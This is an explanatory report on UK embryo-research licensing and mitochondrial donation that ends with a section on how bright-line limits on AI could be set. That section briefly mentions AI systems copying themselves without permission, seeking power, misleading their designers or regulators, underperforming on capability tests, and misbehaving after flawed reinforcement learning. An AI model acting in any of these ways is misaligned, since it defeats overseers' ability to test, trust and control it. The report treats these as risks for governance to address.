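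The MPs thought consultation worthwhile but asked why the HFEA hadn't held it earlier, since scientists had announced their interest in early 2006. One of the applicants told them, "we cannot start". Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA authorises research using human-animal hybrid embryos* reported that the HFEA gave each team a one-year licence after about a year of deliberation. The table can only show these cases as two approvals, although the delay amounted to a temporary refusal for the researchers.

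### Does the committee approve everything?

One explanation for the low refusal rate is that the committee approves whatever it receives. The Crick case gives this some support. The committee considered each of the reviewers' objections and settled them all in the applicant's favour, even though one reviewer had declined to support the research. The minister confirmed in a 2016 answer that the committee may reject its reviewers' advice. Suzi Leather admitted in 2002 that the HFEA had no members who opposed embryo research, which also fits this explanation.

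The other explanation is that weak applications rarely reach the committee. The same minister said that the HFEA works closely with applicants to "resolve any issues" before submission. Projects without ethics approval should normally drop out early, and the HFEA says that it often asks scientists to rewrite their leaflets for donors. Some researchers may never apply, even for projects that the law permits. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, argues that the 14-day limit deters researchers even from projects that would only come close to it.

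The £500 or £750 fee probably deters very few people, because it is tiny beside the cost of running an embryo laboratory for three years. The months of preparation seem a likelier deterrent. A much larger fee might have mattered. The Scientist's *UK stem cell research at risk* reported an earlier HFEA proposal to raise the fee from £200 to £6,000, and researchers said that any increase would stifle new areas of work. According to BioEdge's *Steep fee rises mooted for embryo research in UK*, this was one of three options, all steep.

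The refusal rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. A lax driving examiner would pass everybody, but so would a careful one whose candidates all came from a school that enters only good drivers. The law also allows research for purposes as broad as learning how embryos develop, so a well-prepared scientist should usually succeed even before a strict committee. Early advice and a permissive law could probably explain most of the record, but the committee could also be too ready to agree.

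The most useful evidence would be the HFEA's records of what happens before the committee meets. If many enquiries never become applications, and the abandoned projects are mostly ones that didn't need embryos, then the early stages are filtering out weak proposals. First drafts of applications would also show whether advice led applicants to use fewer embryos or drop an experiment, or only to improve the paperwork. A survey of embryologists could look for sound projects that they never proposed, since these wouldn't appear in the HFEA's files.

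To test the committee itself, the HFEA could publish how often reviewers oppose a project and what the committee then decides. It could also ask independent scientists to judge a sample of past applications without telling them the outcomes. If they would have rejected a fair number that the committee approved, the committee is probably too lenient. The most direct test would be to submit a few invented applications with serious flaws and see whether the committee noticed the flaws.

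## How expert panels judged mitochondrial donation safe enough

A mistaken treatment licence, unlike a mistaken research licence, could lead to the birth of a sick child. The HFEA therefore wanted far more evidence for the use of mitochondrial donation in clinics than it had for Kathy Niakan's gene-editing research. An expert panel reviewed the science four times between 2011 and 2016, but one important safety question was still open when the HFEA agreed to let clinics use the technique.

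### The disease and the two techniques

Mitochondria are small structures that produce most of a cell's energy. They contain a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Mutations in this DNA can cause rare diseases that damage several organs and are sometimes fatal. The HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016) mentions a woman who had lost four pregnancies and two children. The children had died of Leigh syndrome, one of these diseases, at eight months and six years.

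Each cell holds many copies of mitochondrial DNA, and a patient's eggs often contain a mixture of normal and mutant copies. Children usually fall ill only if the mutant share passes a threshold, typically about 60% according to the HFEA's *Scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods to avoid mitochondrial* (2013), although one mutation has caused disease at under 10%. Because the share varies between eggs, a clinic can often test several embryos and implant one with few mutant copies. This doesn't work for a woman whose eggs all have a very high mutant share. By one estimate, about 20% of patients at risk have eggs with only mutant copies.

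A woman at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease can avoid doing so by using a donor's egg, but the child will not be genetically hers. Mitochondrial donation keeps the genetic link because the child inherits her nuclear DNA, which holds nearly all of a person's genes. In maternal spindle transfer, an embryologist takes the spindle and its attached chromosomes out of the patient's unfertilised egg, puts them into a donor egg whose own spindle has been removed, and then fertilises the rebuilt egg.

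In pronuclear transfer, the embryologist first fertilises both the patient's egg and the donor's. For some hours, the chromosomes from egg and sperm stay in two separate packages, called pronuclei. The embryologist removes the pronuclei from the donor's fertilised egg and replaces them with those from the patient's.

With either technique, some of the patient's mitochondria tend to travel with the chromosomes. This carryover is usually small, but the carried-over DNA may multiply faster than the donor's and grow to a large share of the total, which is called reversion. In a baby, reversion could bring back the disease that the treatment was supposed to prevent.

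### From a reserved power to a named patient

British law generally lets clinics implant only embryos with unaltered DNA. In 2008 Parliament kept this rule but allowed for one later exception, by regulation, for a process "designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease". Parliament made the exception in February 2015, after an HFEA public consultation found general support alongside concerns about safety. The regulations allow spindle transfer and pronuclear transfer only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, so using them to treat infertility is still illegal.

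The regulations came into force on 29 October 2015, but no clinic could offer mitochondrial donation yet. According to the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2016), the board had agreed to accept no applications until the expert panel was satisfied with the outstanding experiments. The board gave its general approval on 15 December 2016, and in 2017 the HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle, which still needed separate permission for each patient.

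Parliament decided whether the treatment was acceptable in principle, and the HFEA's board decided whether the evidence was good enough. The HFEA's Licence Committee then judged whether a clinic's embryologists were skilled enough, and its Statutory Approvals Committee judged whether a particular patient needed the treatment. This division let MPs vote in 2015 before critical experiments were finished, since their vote would legalise the treatment but clinics would still need the HFEA's approval to offer it.

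It also let each body rely on the others. An MP with doubts about safety could vote to legalise the techniques and trust the HFEA to refuse permission if they proved unsafe. HFEA staff later cited the techniques' legality to support their plan for introducing them.

### The experiments the panel asked for

The health secretary asked for the first review in February 2011. The HFEA's *Call for evidence* (2011) gave scientists until 15 March to respond. The panel reported on 18 April, according to Medical News Today, under the joint chairmanship of Neva Haites of the University of Aberdeen and Peter Braude of King's College London. It thought the techniques promising but found few data, and it wanted researchers to do three critical experiments before any clinic used them:

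- spindle transfer in human eggs that researchers then fertilise with sperm, instead of activating them artificially
- pronuclear transfer in normally fertilised human eggs, with ordinary IVF embryos for comparison
- pronuclear transfer in monkeys, leading to normal offspring

By the second review, in March 2013, researchers had done the first experiment on 65 donated eggs. Just over half fertilised abnormally, but embryologists can spot such eggs under a microscope, and the remaining embryos developed about as well as untouched ones. The panel worried mainly that patients might need several rounds of treatment to get one suitable embryo.

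The 2013 panel dropped the monkey experiment. Unpublished results suggested that fertilised macaque eggs survived pronuclear transfer poorly, and macaque eggs differ from human eggs in other ways, such as their sensitivity to freezing. The panel doubted that macaques were a good enough model and thought it wrong to experiment on primates when the results were unlikely to be informative.

The panel's reasons for dropping the monkey test hold up fairly well, since pronuclear transfer was starting to work in human eggs, where it needed to work. A sceptic could still object that the panel dropped the test because the technique was failing it. As far as the panel knew, pronuclear transfer, which Newcastle later used on patients, had never produced a live monkey. The five monkeys the panel could study came from spindle transfer and seemed healthy.

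The same review added critical experiments in which researchers would grow stem cells from treated embryos and track the carried-over mitochondrial DNA. Researchers can't track this DNA in an embryo after it implants, but stem cells keep dividing and copying their mitochondrial DNA for months. These experiments later revealed reversion, in which the proportion of carried-over DNA rises again.

Andy Greenfield, a Medical Research Council scientist and HFEA board member, chaired the panel for the next review, the HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods to avoid* (2014). The panel considered 17 submissions and reported good progress, but still listed both experiments on human eggs as critical. Some experts also wanted tests on eggs from women who carried the disease. The panel did not insist on these tests, because they would mean asking women with little time left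 to have a child to give up eggs for research.

If the panel had kept its 2011 list of critical experiments, researchers would have had to keep attempting the experiments in monkeys, and the stem cell work would have had lower priority. Revising the list probably produced better evidence, but it also made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the panel was raising or lowering its standard.

### "Does not suggest that these techniques are unsafe"

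In each of its first three reviews, the panel concluded that the evidence "does not suggest that these techniques are unsafe". This means only that nobody had found a sign of serious harm, which would also have been true if nobody had done any experiments. The conclusion is more reassuring if the experiments were likely to reveal harm, but few had been done by 2011.

In 2014 the panel wrote that researchers still had to complete some experiments before clinics offered treatment, so anyone who took the sentence as approval had overlooked that condition. The panel itself later came close to misreading the sentence. Its 2016 review recalled that two years earlier it had considered the methods "not unsafe", which is a much stronger claim because it is about the techniques themselves.

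The cautious wording was enough for Parliament, which only had to decide whether the HFEA should be able to license the treatment. The HFEA's board needed a positive judgement, which the panel gave in 2016 when it called the methods "sufficiently safe to proceed cautiously and in restricted circumstances".

### What the laboratories found in 2016

The fourth review centred on experiments by three groups, led by Dieter Egli in New York, Mary Herbert in Newcastle and Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon. Each group measured carryover in embryos and then grew stem cells from some of them.

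| Group | Technique | Carryover in embryos | Stem cell lines with reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Spindle transfer, with artificially activated eggs | 0.2% on average | 1 of 8 |
| Newcastle | Pronuclear transfer | Under 2% in 79% of embryos, never above 5% | 1 of 5 |
| Oregon | Spindle transfer, with fertilised eggs | Under 1% | 3 of 18 |

The carryover results were good. The Newcastle team had also found that moving the pronuclei about eight hours after adding the sperm, instead of just before the egg first divides, raised survival from 59% to 92%.

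The problem was in the stem cells, where 5 of 31 lines (16%) reverted. With so few lines, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 33%. In the New York line, the share of carried-over mitochondrial DNA rose from 1.3% to 53.2% over many months, then fell back to 1%. In the three Oregon lines, it rose until researchers could no longer detect any of the donor's mitochondrial DNA.

The panel considered several explanations and couldn't settle on one. High carryover might be the cause, since the Newcastle line that reverted had started with the most, 4%, but the lines that reverted in New York and Oregon had started with much less. The transferred mitochondria might stay clumped together and end up concentrated in a few cells. Or the stem cells might be a poor guide to what happens in embryos, since the cells they come from exist in a real embryo for only a few hours.

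Some versions of mitochondrial DNA might also copy themselves faster than others. The Oregon group had evidence for this from two of its lines that reverted, in which the donor's DNA carried a variant that produced only a quarter of the usual amount of a molecule needed for copying.

If that explanation is right, clinics could one day choose donors whose mitochondrial DNA copies itself quickly. The panel advised clinics to consider matching donors and patients by their broad type of mitochondrial DNA. But the donor and patient had the same type in the Newcastle line that reverted, and different types in the stable lines, so matching does not reliably prevent reversion.

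### Why the panel did not wait

The 2016 panel had six members: Greenfield, Braude, Frances Flinter, Robin Lovell-Badge, Caroline Ogilvie and Tony Perry. The HFEA chose people with no direct interest in the outcome. The panel met five times and questioned seven outside researchers, including Egli, who was concerned about reversion, and the Newcastle scientists who had developed the treatment. The public call for evidence was open for only eight days in July.

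The panel considered advising the HFEA to wait until scientists understood reversion, but thought this "too cautious" because patients needed the treatment and the risk might be small and partly manageable through tests during pregnancy. Embryo testing, which was already legal, also left many children with more mutant DNA than the new techniques were likely to carry over. The panel was also somewhat reassured by a boy born in 2016, after a New York team performed spindle transfer at its own clinic and implanted the embryo in Mexico. Mutant copies made up 5.7% of the mitochondrial DNA in the embryo and an average of 1.6% at birth. But he was only one baby, and if reversion happened in one case out of six, he would probably not have shown it.

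Greenfield told the board that further stem cell research might not improve understanding of reversion, because nobody knew whether the cells behaved like a developing embryo (Barton, 2016, *Minutes of Authority meeting 15 December 2016*). Learning more would require data from patients.

This was a good reason not to wait for more stem cell results, but the panel's list of further research included a more promising experiment, which would use the new 13-day embryo cultures to see whether reversion starts around implantation. The panel noted that following whole embryos into the next stage would break the 14-day limit. So a bright-line prohibition prevented researchers from gathering evidence that might have helped a licensing decision. The shorter experiment was legal, and a clear result might have been worth a year's delay, although fertility declines with age and some patients could have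 lost their chance.

The panel limited treatment to patients whom embryo testing was unlikely to help. If, for illustration, reversion made one in six treated children ill, a woman whose embryos nearly all have dangerous levels of mutant DNA would still have better prospects with mitochondrial donation than with embryo testing. But a woman who could probably have a healthy child through embryo testing would be taking an extra risk for little benefit.

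The restriction did not make the treatment safer. Greenfield told the board that it was an ethical decision, with no scientific evidence that safety was easier to demonstrate in these patients. If anything, reversion could harm their children more. Their eggs contain only mutant copies, so any of their mitochondrial DNA that multiplies will be mutant. In patients whose eggs also contain normal copies, the DNA that multiplies may be normal, as it was in the only Oregon line that both came from a patient and reverted. The restriction still makes sense because these patients had the least to lose by trying.

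### Critics who thought the evidence too thin

The campaign group Human Genetics Alert argued that nobody needed to take these risks, since egg donation already prevents the disease safely. The panel agreed that egg donation is safe and guarantees that the mother doesn't pass on the disease, but it wanted patients to have the option of a genetically related child. Expertise in embryology can't settle how much risk a genetic link is worth. Parliament had arguably answered that question when it passed the regulations, because patients who were content to use a donor's egg didn't need them.

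Human Genetics Alert also complained that the 2011 review had virtually ignored epigenetics, the chemical changes to DNA that control which genes are active. The 2013 review covered the subject in one paragraph. The panel could not rule out such changes but knew of no evidence that they did significant harm, and monkeys born from spindle transfer were healthy after three years.

Edward Morrow of the University of Sussex and colleagues raised the possibility that a new combination of nuclear and mitochondrial DNA might work badly, because the two evolve together. The panel thought the risk was very low because ordinary reproduction makes new combinations all the time. Half of a child's nuclear genes come from the father and are new to the mother's mitochondria.

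A mouse experiment in 2016 gave Morrow's concern some support. Researchers swapped mitochondria between two subspecies, and one of the two combinations produced a single live pup from 359 embryos. But the subspecies' mitochondrial DNA differed at 391 points, while two people most often differ at around 45. In another mouse study that year, animals with foreign mitochondria lived longer than usual. The panel's answer seems convincing for large effects, but a small effect on health in later life would be much harder to exclude.

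Morrow and a co-author, Ingleby, also argued that Newcastle's conclusions were premature without enough data for proper statistical modelling. The Newcastle team defended its analysis. The panel replied that a study that could provide those data would probably need large numbers of human embryos, which was "neither feasible nor ethically unproblematic". This explains why the evidence was limited, but the critics could still be right that there was too little of it.

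An American committee convened by the National Academies proposed a stricter precaution of implanting only male embryos until there was clear evidence of safety, because men don't pass on their mitochondria. An earlier monkey experiment had provided some evidence of a risk to later generations. In 2 of 24 eggs from female fetuses, about 15% of the mitochondrial DNA was carried over, although the fetuses' other tissues had almost none.

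The British panel rejected the idea of selecting embryos by sex. A clinic would have to remove cells from an already manipulated embryo to learn its sex, and would then discard about half of the embryos. British law also forbids sex selection for this purpose. The panel had already recommended that girls born from the treatment have their own eggs or embryos tested if they later want children.

The panel's most general answer to its critics was that research "can never answer every question before a new treatment is offered". That is true of every new treatment, including those that nobody should offer yet, so it can't show that this one was ready. The details of this case gave the panel a better argument, because most of the experiments it had asked for had gone well, the remaining doubt was hard to resolve in a laboratory, and some patients had no other way to have a healthy child of their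 own.

### What the HFEA approved

The board decided two weeks after the panel published its review. All ten members present agreed, and two absent members sent their support. Greenfield, who had chaired the panel, was one of the ten. Board members worried that too few geneticists knew enough about mitochondrial disease to advise the HFEA's committees. Staff replied that the HFEA could call on experts abroad to avoid conflicts of interest in such a narrow field.

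The standards the board adopted for embryologists require that more than 70% of embryos survive the procedure and that treated embryos reach the five-day stage at least half as often as untreated ones. Carryover must average no more than 2%, with no embryo above 10%. The HFEA's staff judged the survival and carryover standards achievable, citing Newcastle's published results.

These standards measure an embryologist's skill and offer limited protection against reversion. According to modelling the panel had considered, disease has a significant chance of recurring above 5%, half the 10% ceiling. Four of the five stem cell lines that reverted had started with under 2%. The panel also did not expect clinics to test each embryo before implanting it, because removing cells might damage it and reversion would happen later anyway.

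Approval of individual patients deals more directly with risk. The clinic must show that the patient's children would face a significant risk of serious disease, and the treating doctor must explain why embryo testing is unsuitable. An outside expert reviews that explanation before the Statutory Approvals Committee decides. The clinic must also have a plan for monitoring the children's health, although parents may decline to take part.

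### The first eight babies

The HFEA (2025) reports that the committee had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025. Two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year reported eight births among the first 22 women to have pronuclear transfer. The HFEA counts 25 women, perhaps because it counted from an earlier stage of treatment.

Mutant copies made up 5%, 12% and 16% of the mitochondrial DNA in three of the babies. Levels in the other five were very low. All eight were far below the 60% at which these diseases typically appear. Without treatment, their mothers would probably have had children with very high levels, so mitochondrial donation has so far worked as a way of reducing risk.

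The results also suggest that the stem cell findings were a useful warning. Newcastle's research embryos never had more than 5% carryover, so levels of 12% and 16% probably mean that the carried-over DNA multiplied during pregnancy, though those embryos may have started with unusually high levels. The increase was much smaller than in the worst stem cell lines, but it seems to have affected at least two of the eight babies, so it may not be rare.

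Levels may also change after birth. The 2016 panel knew of a child, born after embryo testing, with 15% mutant copies in cheek cells at birth and 47% in blood six weeks later. With only eight children, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% (at 95% confidence) even if all of them stay well, so their health over the coming years will matter more than the first results.

The panel said the HFEA could extend the treatment to other patients if it proved safe, with no significant reversion. That is harder to argue now that two babies have had more than 10% mutant copies, and starting with patients who had no better option looks wiser than it did in 2016. Embryo testing has had worse individual results, however, including one baby with 63% mutant copies among the 11 births the panel listed.

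### What the HFEA wanted to change

Thompson credited "robust but flexible regulatory processes" for the safe use of the treatment. Three years earlier, the HFEA had been less satisfied with its powers, writing in *The regulation of scientific developments* that the Act gives it no explicit options between "authorised for treatment" and "not authorised".

Once the HFEA authorises a new fertility treatment, any licensed clinic can usually use it in line with its licence, without seeking approval for each patient. Clinics must report their results after two years, but the Act doesn't let the HFEA set quality standards for that evidence. If the reports are poor, the HFEA may extend the review period, and clinics continue treating patients while the HFEA remains "relatively unsighted on the outcomes". The HFEA can withdraw an authorisation, but it can't require clinics to offer a new treatment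 only as part of research.

Weak control after approval makes the first decision harder. The regulator can demand very strong evidence at the start and wrongly refuse some treatments that are safe enough, or it can approve early and risk allowing an unsafe one, a mistake it may be slow to notice. The HFEA suggested letting clinics try some new treatments in a regulatory sandbox, a limited and closely monitored setting. It admitted that this would take more staff time and might expose more patients to risk.

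Mitochondrial donation already has some of these controls, since the regulations require approval for each patient and the HFEA added its own limits. But the regulations permit only two named techniques, which excludes a third, polar body transfer. Polar bodies are tiny cells that an egg sheds as it matures and after fertilisation. They contain a set of the woman's chromosomes but very few mitochondria, so moving those chromosomes into a donor egg should carry over almost none of her mitochondria, and reversion cannot happen without such carryover.

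The panel saw great promise in this technique in 2014. By 2016 researchers had grown human embryos with it, and chromosome faults were about as common in them as in ordinary embryos. The HFEA still can't license the technique, however good the evidence becomes, unless ministers get Parliament to approve new regulations, so patients can't yet have what may turn out to be the safer treatment. The HFEA wants Parliament to write principles into the Act and let the regulator decide which techniques meet them.

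## What a fixed limit on AI could be drawn on

A prosecutor could prove a breach of the 14-day limit on embryo research with two dates from a laboratory's records. A ban on dangerous AI would need evidence that outsiders could check about as easily. Campaigners, scientists and companies have suggested bans on certain uses or behaviours, or limits on a model's capabilities in tests, its risk, its training compute and its accuracy at predicting text.

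### Uses of AI

The European Union already bans some uses. Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since February 2025 and originally prohibited eight practices:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them unfairly because of the score
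- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality
- building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions

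In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to amend Article 5 of the AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual abuse images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban is due to apply from December 2026. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Some of these breaches would be fairly easy to prove, since a scraped database of faces is itself evidence. Manipulation is harder to prove because a regulator has to show that a technique materially distorted people's behaviour and that it caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. A company could contest both points. The 1990 Act's clause on "altering the genetic structure of any cell" had the same weakness. It looked firm, but lawyers questioned what it covered.

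The exceptions for police turn the last of the original eight bans into a system of case-by-case permission. Police may use live identification to look for abducted or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use, and can do so when the case is strong enough.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI but does not limit what a model can do. A company that developed a model able to help novices build biological weapons would not break it, although other parts of the Act would require the company to assess and reduce the risk. A ban on implanting edited embryos works because only clinics can implant them, and clinics are few and licensed. But anyone with access to a capable model can try to misuse it, and fines based on turnover won't deter terrorists.

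### Behaviours

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them, but left governments to choose the lines. The organisers gave examples of uses to ban, such as putting AI in command of nuclear weapons, and of behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission. The 2025 Athens Roundtable, part of a series of meetings on AI and the rule of law, named seven domains for red lines. Naming domains narrows the options but doesn't specify which acts would be a breach.

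Chinese and Western scientists had already proposed more specific wording in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, list the five red lines. No AI system should:

- be able to copy itself, or make itself better, unless people have expressly agreed and helped
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
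- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

Only the line on power is strictly about behaviour. Three of the others contain the words "be able to", so a system would break them by having an ability, even if it never used it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes the line on copying without those words, which changes the rule. An investigator could enforce a ban on self-copying by looking for copies, perhaps in a data centre's logs, but enforcing a ban on the ability to copy would require a test.

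One advantage of banning behaviour is that a recorded act is hard to dispute. But the evidence comes only after the act, and is little use if the act was a successful cyberattack. It is also unclear who has broken the rule. A scientist who keeps an embryo to day 15 has chosen to do so, whereas a model might copy itself even though its developer tried to prevent it. The law could punish the developer regardless of intent, which would encourage care but also give developers a reason not to look closely at what their systems do. The ban on deception is the hardest to enforce, because a system that broke it would have misled the people responsible for noticing.

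### Tested capabilities

Schuett and colleagues define a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer adds, so theirs is a true bright-line prohibition. An evaluation could prove a breach, for example if a model guided a novice through growing a dangerous virus. A poor result proves much less, since the testers may have prompted the model badly or the model may have performed below its ability. A developer could therefore stay under the limit by testing carelessly. A laboratory can't avoid the 14-day limit on embryo research this way, because that limit takes effect after 14 days whether or not anyone keeps count.

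The broadest limit on capability is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for prohibiting the development of such AI until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed the statement.

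Those conditions don't stop it from being a bright line, since no official could exempt a single company in the meantime. But no one could prove a breach until a superintelligent system existed, when enforcement might be impossible. A ban on developing one has to stop developers before then, so it needs a proxy that they would reach first.

### Estimated risk

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation limit risk, defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. A similar limit for AI might forbid any model with more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a thousand people. The limit would apply to every kind of danger and would not depend on how developers build their models. To prove a breach, a regulator would have to show that the probability was above one in a million, but a new kind of model has no accident record from which to calculate it.

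Schuett and colleagues surveyed support for this and other limits. They invited 379 people, most of them members of an AI expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Of those invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They could rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

Respondents agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (mean response 1.22), but their mean response was 0.00 on whether exceeding a threshold should automatically prevent release. They also agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44) and that reliable ways of estimating risk are lacking (1.23). In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, one complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

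The experts wanted someone to consider the risk estimate but did not trust it to settle the matter, so their answers fit licensing better than prohibition. If a ban relied on estimated risk, two competent analysts could disagree about whether a company had broken the law.

### Training compute

Training compute is much easier to count. For many language models, a reasonable estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of values that training adjusts, multiplied by the number of words or word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion adjustable values, trained on 10 trillion fragments, takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. An inspector can check this estimate against the number of chips used and how long they ran.

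The fullest proposal for a ban of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and monitor training from 10^22. Member states would track AI chips and check how they were used. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, partly because better methods could make the compute limit useless.

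Compute thresholds have so far triggered extra requirements, not bans. Schuett and colleagues describe how the EU uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, whose developers then have extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, placed requirements on companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations.

The experts in the survey were unenthusiastic about compute thresholds. Their mean agreement that some thresholds should use training compute was 0.28, and no other statement divided them more. They agreed more strongly (1.20) that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a model poses unacceptable risk. Using compute to select models for closer examination had more support (0.68), but private-sector participants averaged −0.17, against 0.79 for everyone else. Companies would bear the cost of the extra scrutiny, which may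 explain some of the gap.

A compute limit can miss models that advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), outsiders had long overestimated what the biggest models cost to train.

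If a government had banned training runs above 10^26 operations in 2023 to prevent models far more capable than those of the day, most of the 2026 Claude models would still have been legal. The ban would have limited operations, but models would have grown more capable within that limit because developers had learned to get more from each operation. Even Anthropic seems not to have expected this. Willison (2025) reported the company's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that "future models will be much bigger".

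Users of LessWrong, a forum where software engineers and researchers discuss AI, disagreed about how much Anthropic's disclosure matters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that Anthropic's figure includes the training that follows the initial stage. If dangerous models need less compute than governments assumed, a secret project could train one on chips that nobody monitors. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's wording covers only "most" models, so the company's strongest models could still have used more than 10^26. He thought the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

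Nesov's point limits what the disclosure proves, but a ban would still have to deal with the models that fell below the limit. The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower than 10^26, so it would probably have stopped many of them. It would also stop many harmless models, and its margin would shrink as training methods improved. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take less than 10^24 in a little over four years. The treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but investigators would find such research much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

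### Scores for predicting text

In late November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits that would use a different number, perplexity, as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to assign a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

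A limit on perplexity would forbid developers to go below a certain score. Its one large advantage over a compute limit is that it accounts for better pretraining methods. A developer that finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the operations would use less compute to reach the same perplexity. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that pretraining loss has remained a good measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete.

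On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a broader OpenAI proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI developers to accept "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and to pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

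In a commentary that reuses OpenAI's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" (Downes, 2026). That is a little harsh, since a limit that holds until developers can monitor their models would still restrict them in the meantime. But it would not be a bright line, because a developer could cross it by showing good enough safeguards. It would resemble a licence condition without a licensing authority, and AI companies have changed their own safety promises before. The proposed SAFE AI Act would go further by creating a legal power to cap the growth of capabilities.

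In a 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared limits and published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, loss misses what happens after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Kaplan compared the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal gives the figures:

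| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores 12 points below o3, so a loss limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most, which is what a ban has to limit.

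Second, a developer could cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that remains very capable but gives the letter Z a probability of zero. The first Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones, such as changing how the model divides text into fragments.

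Third, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit meant to gain time for safety work could make models more dangerous.

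Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, and the capability scores are Anthropic's own. The argument doesn't depend much on either fact, because the losses are OpenAI's figures and the gaps in ability are large. It is less clear how far reinforcement learning can improve models without better pretraining. If its gains soon level off, a perplexity limit would still hold back progress in the long run. Larsen and colleagues doubt that developers could count on this. They think further training may already be able to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

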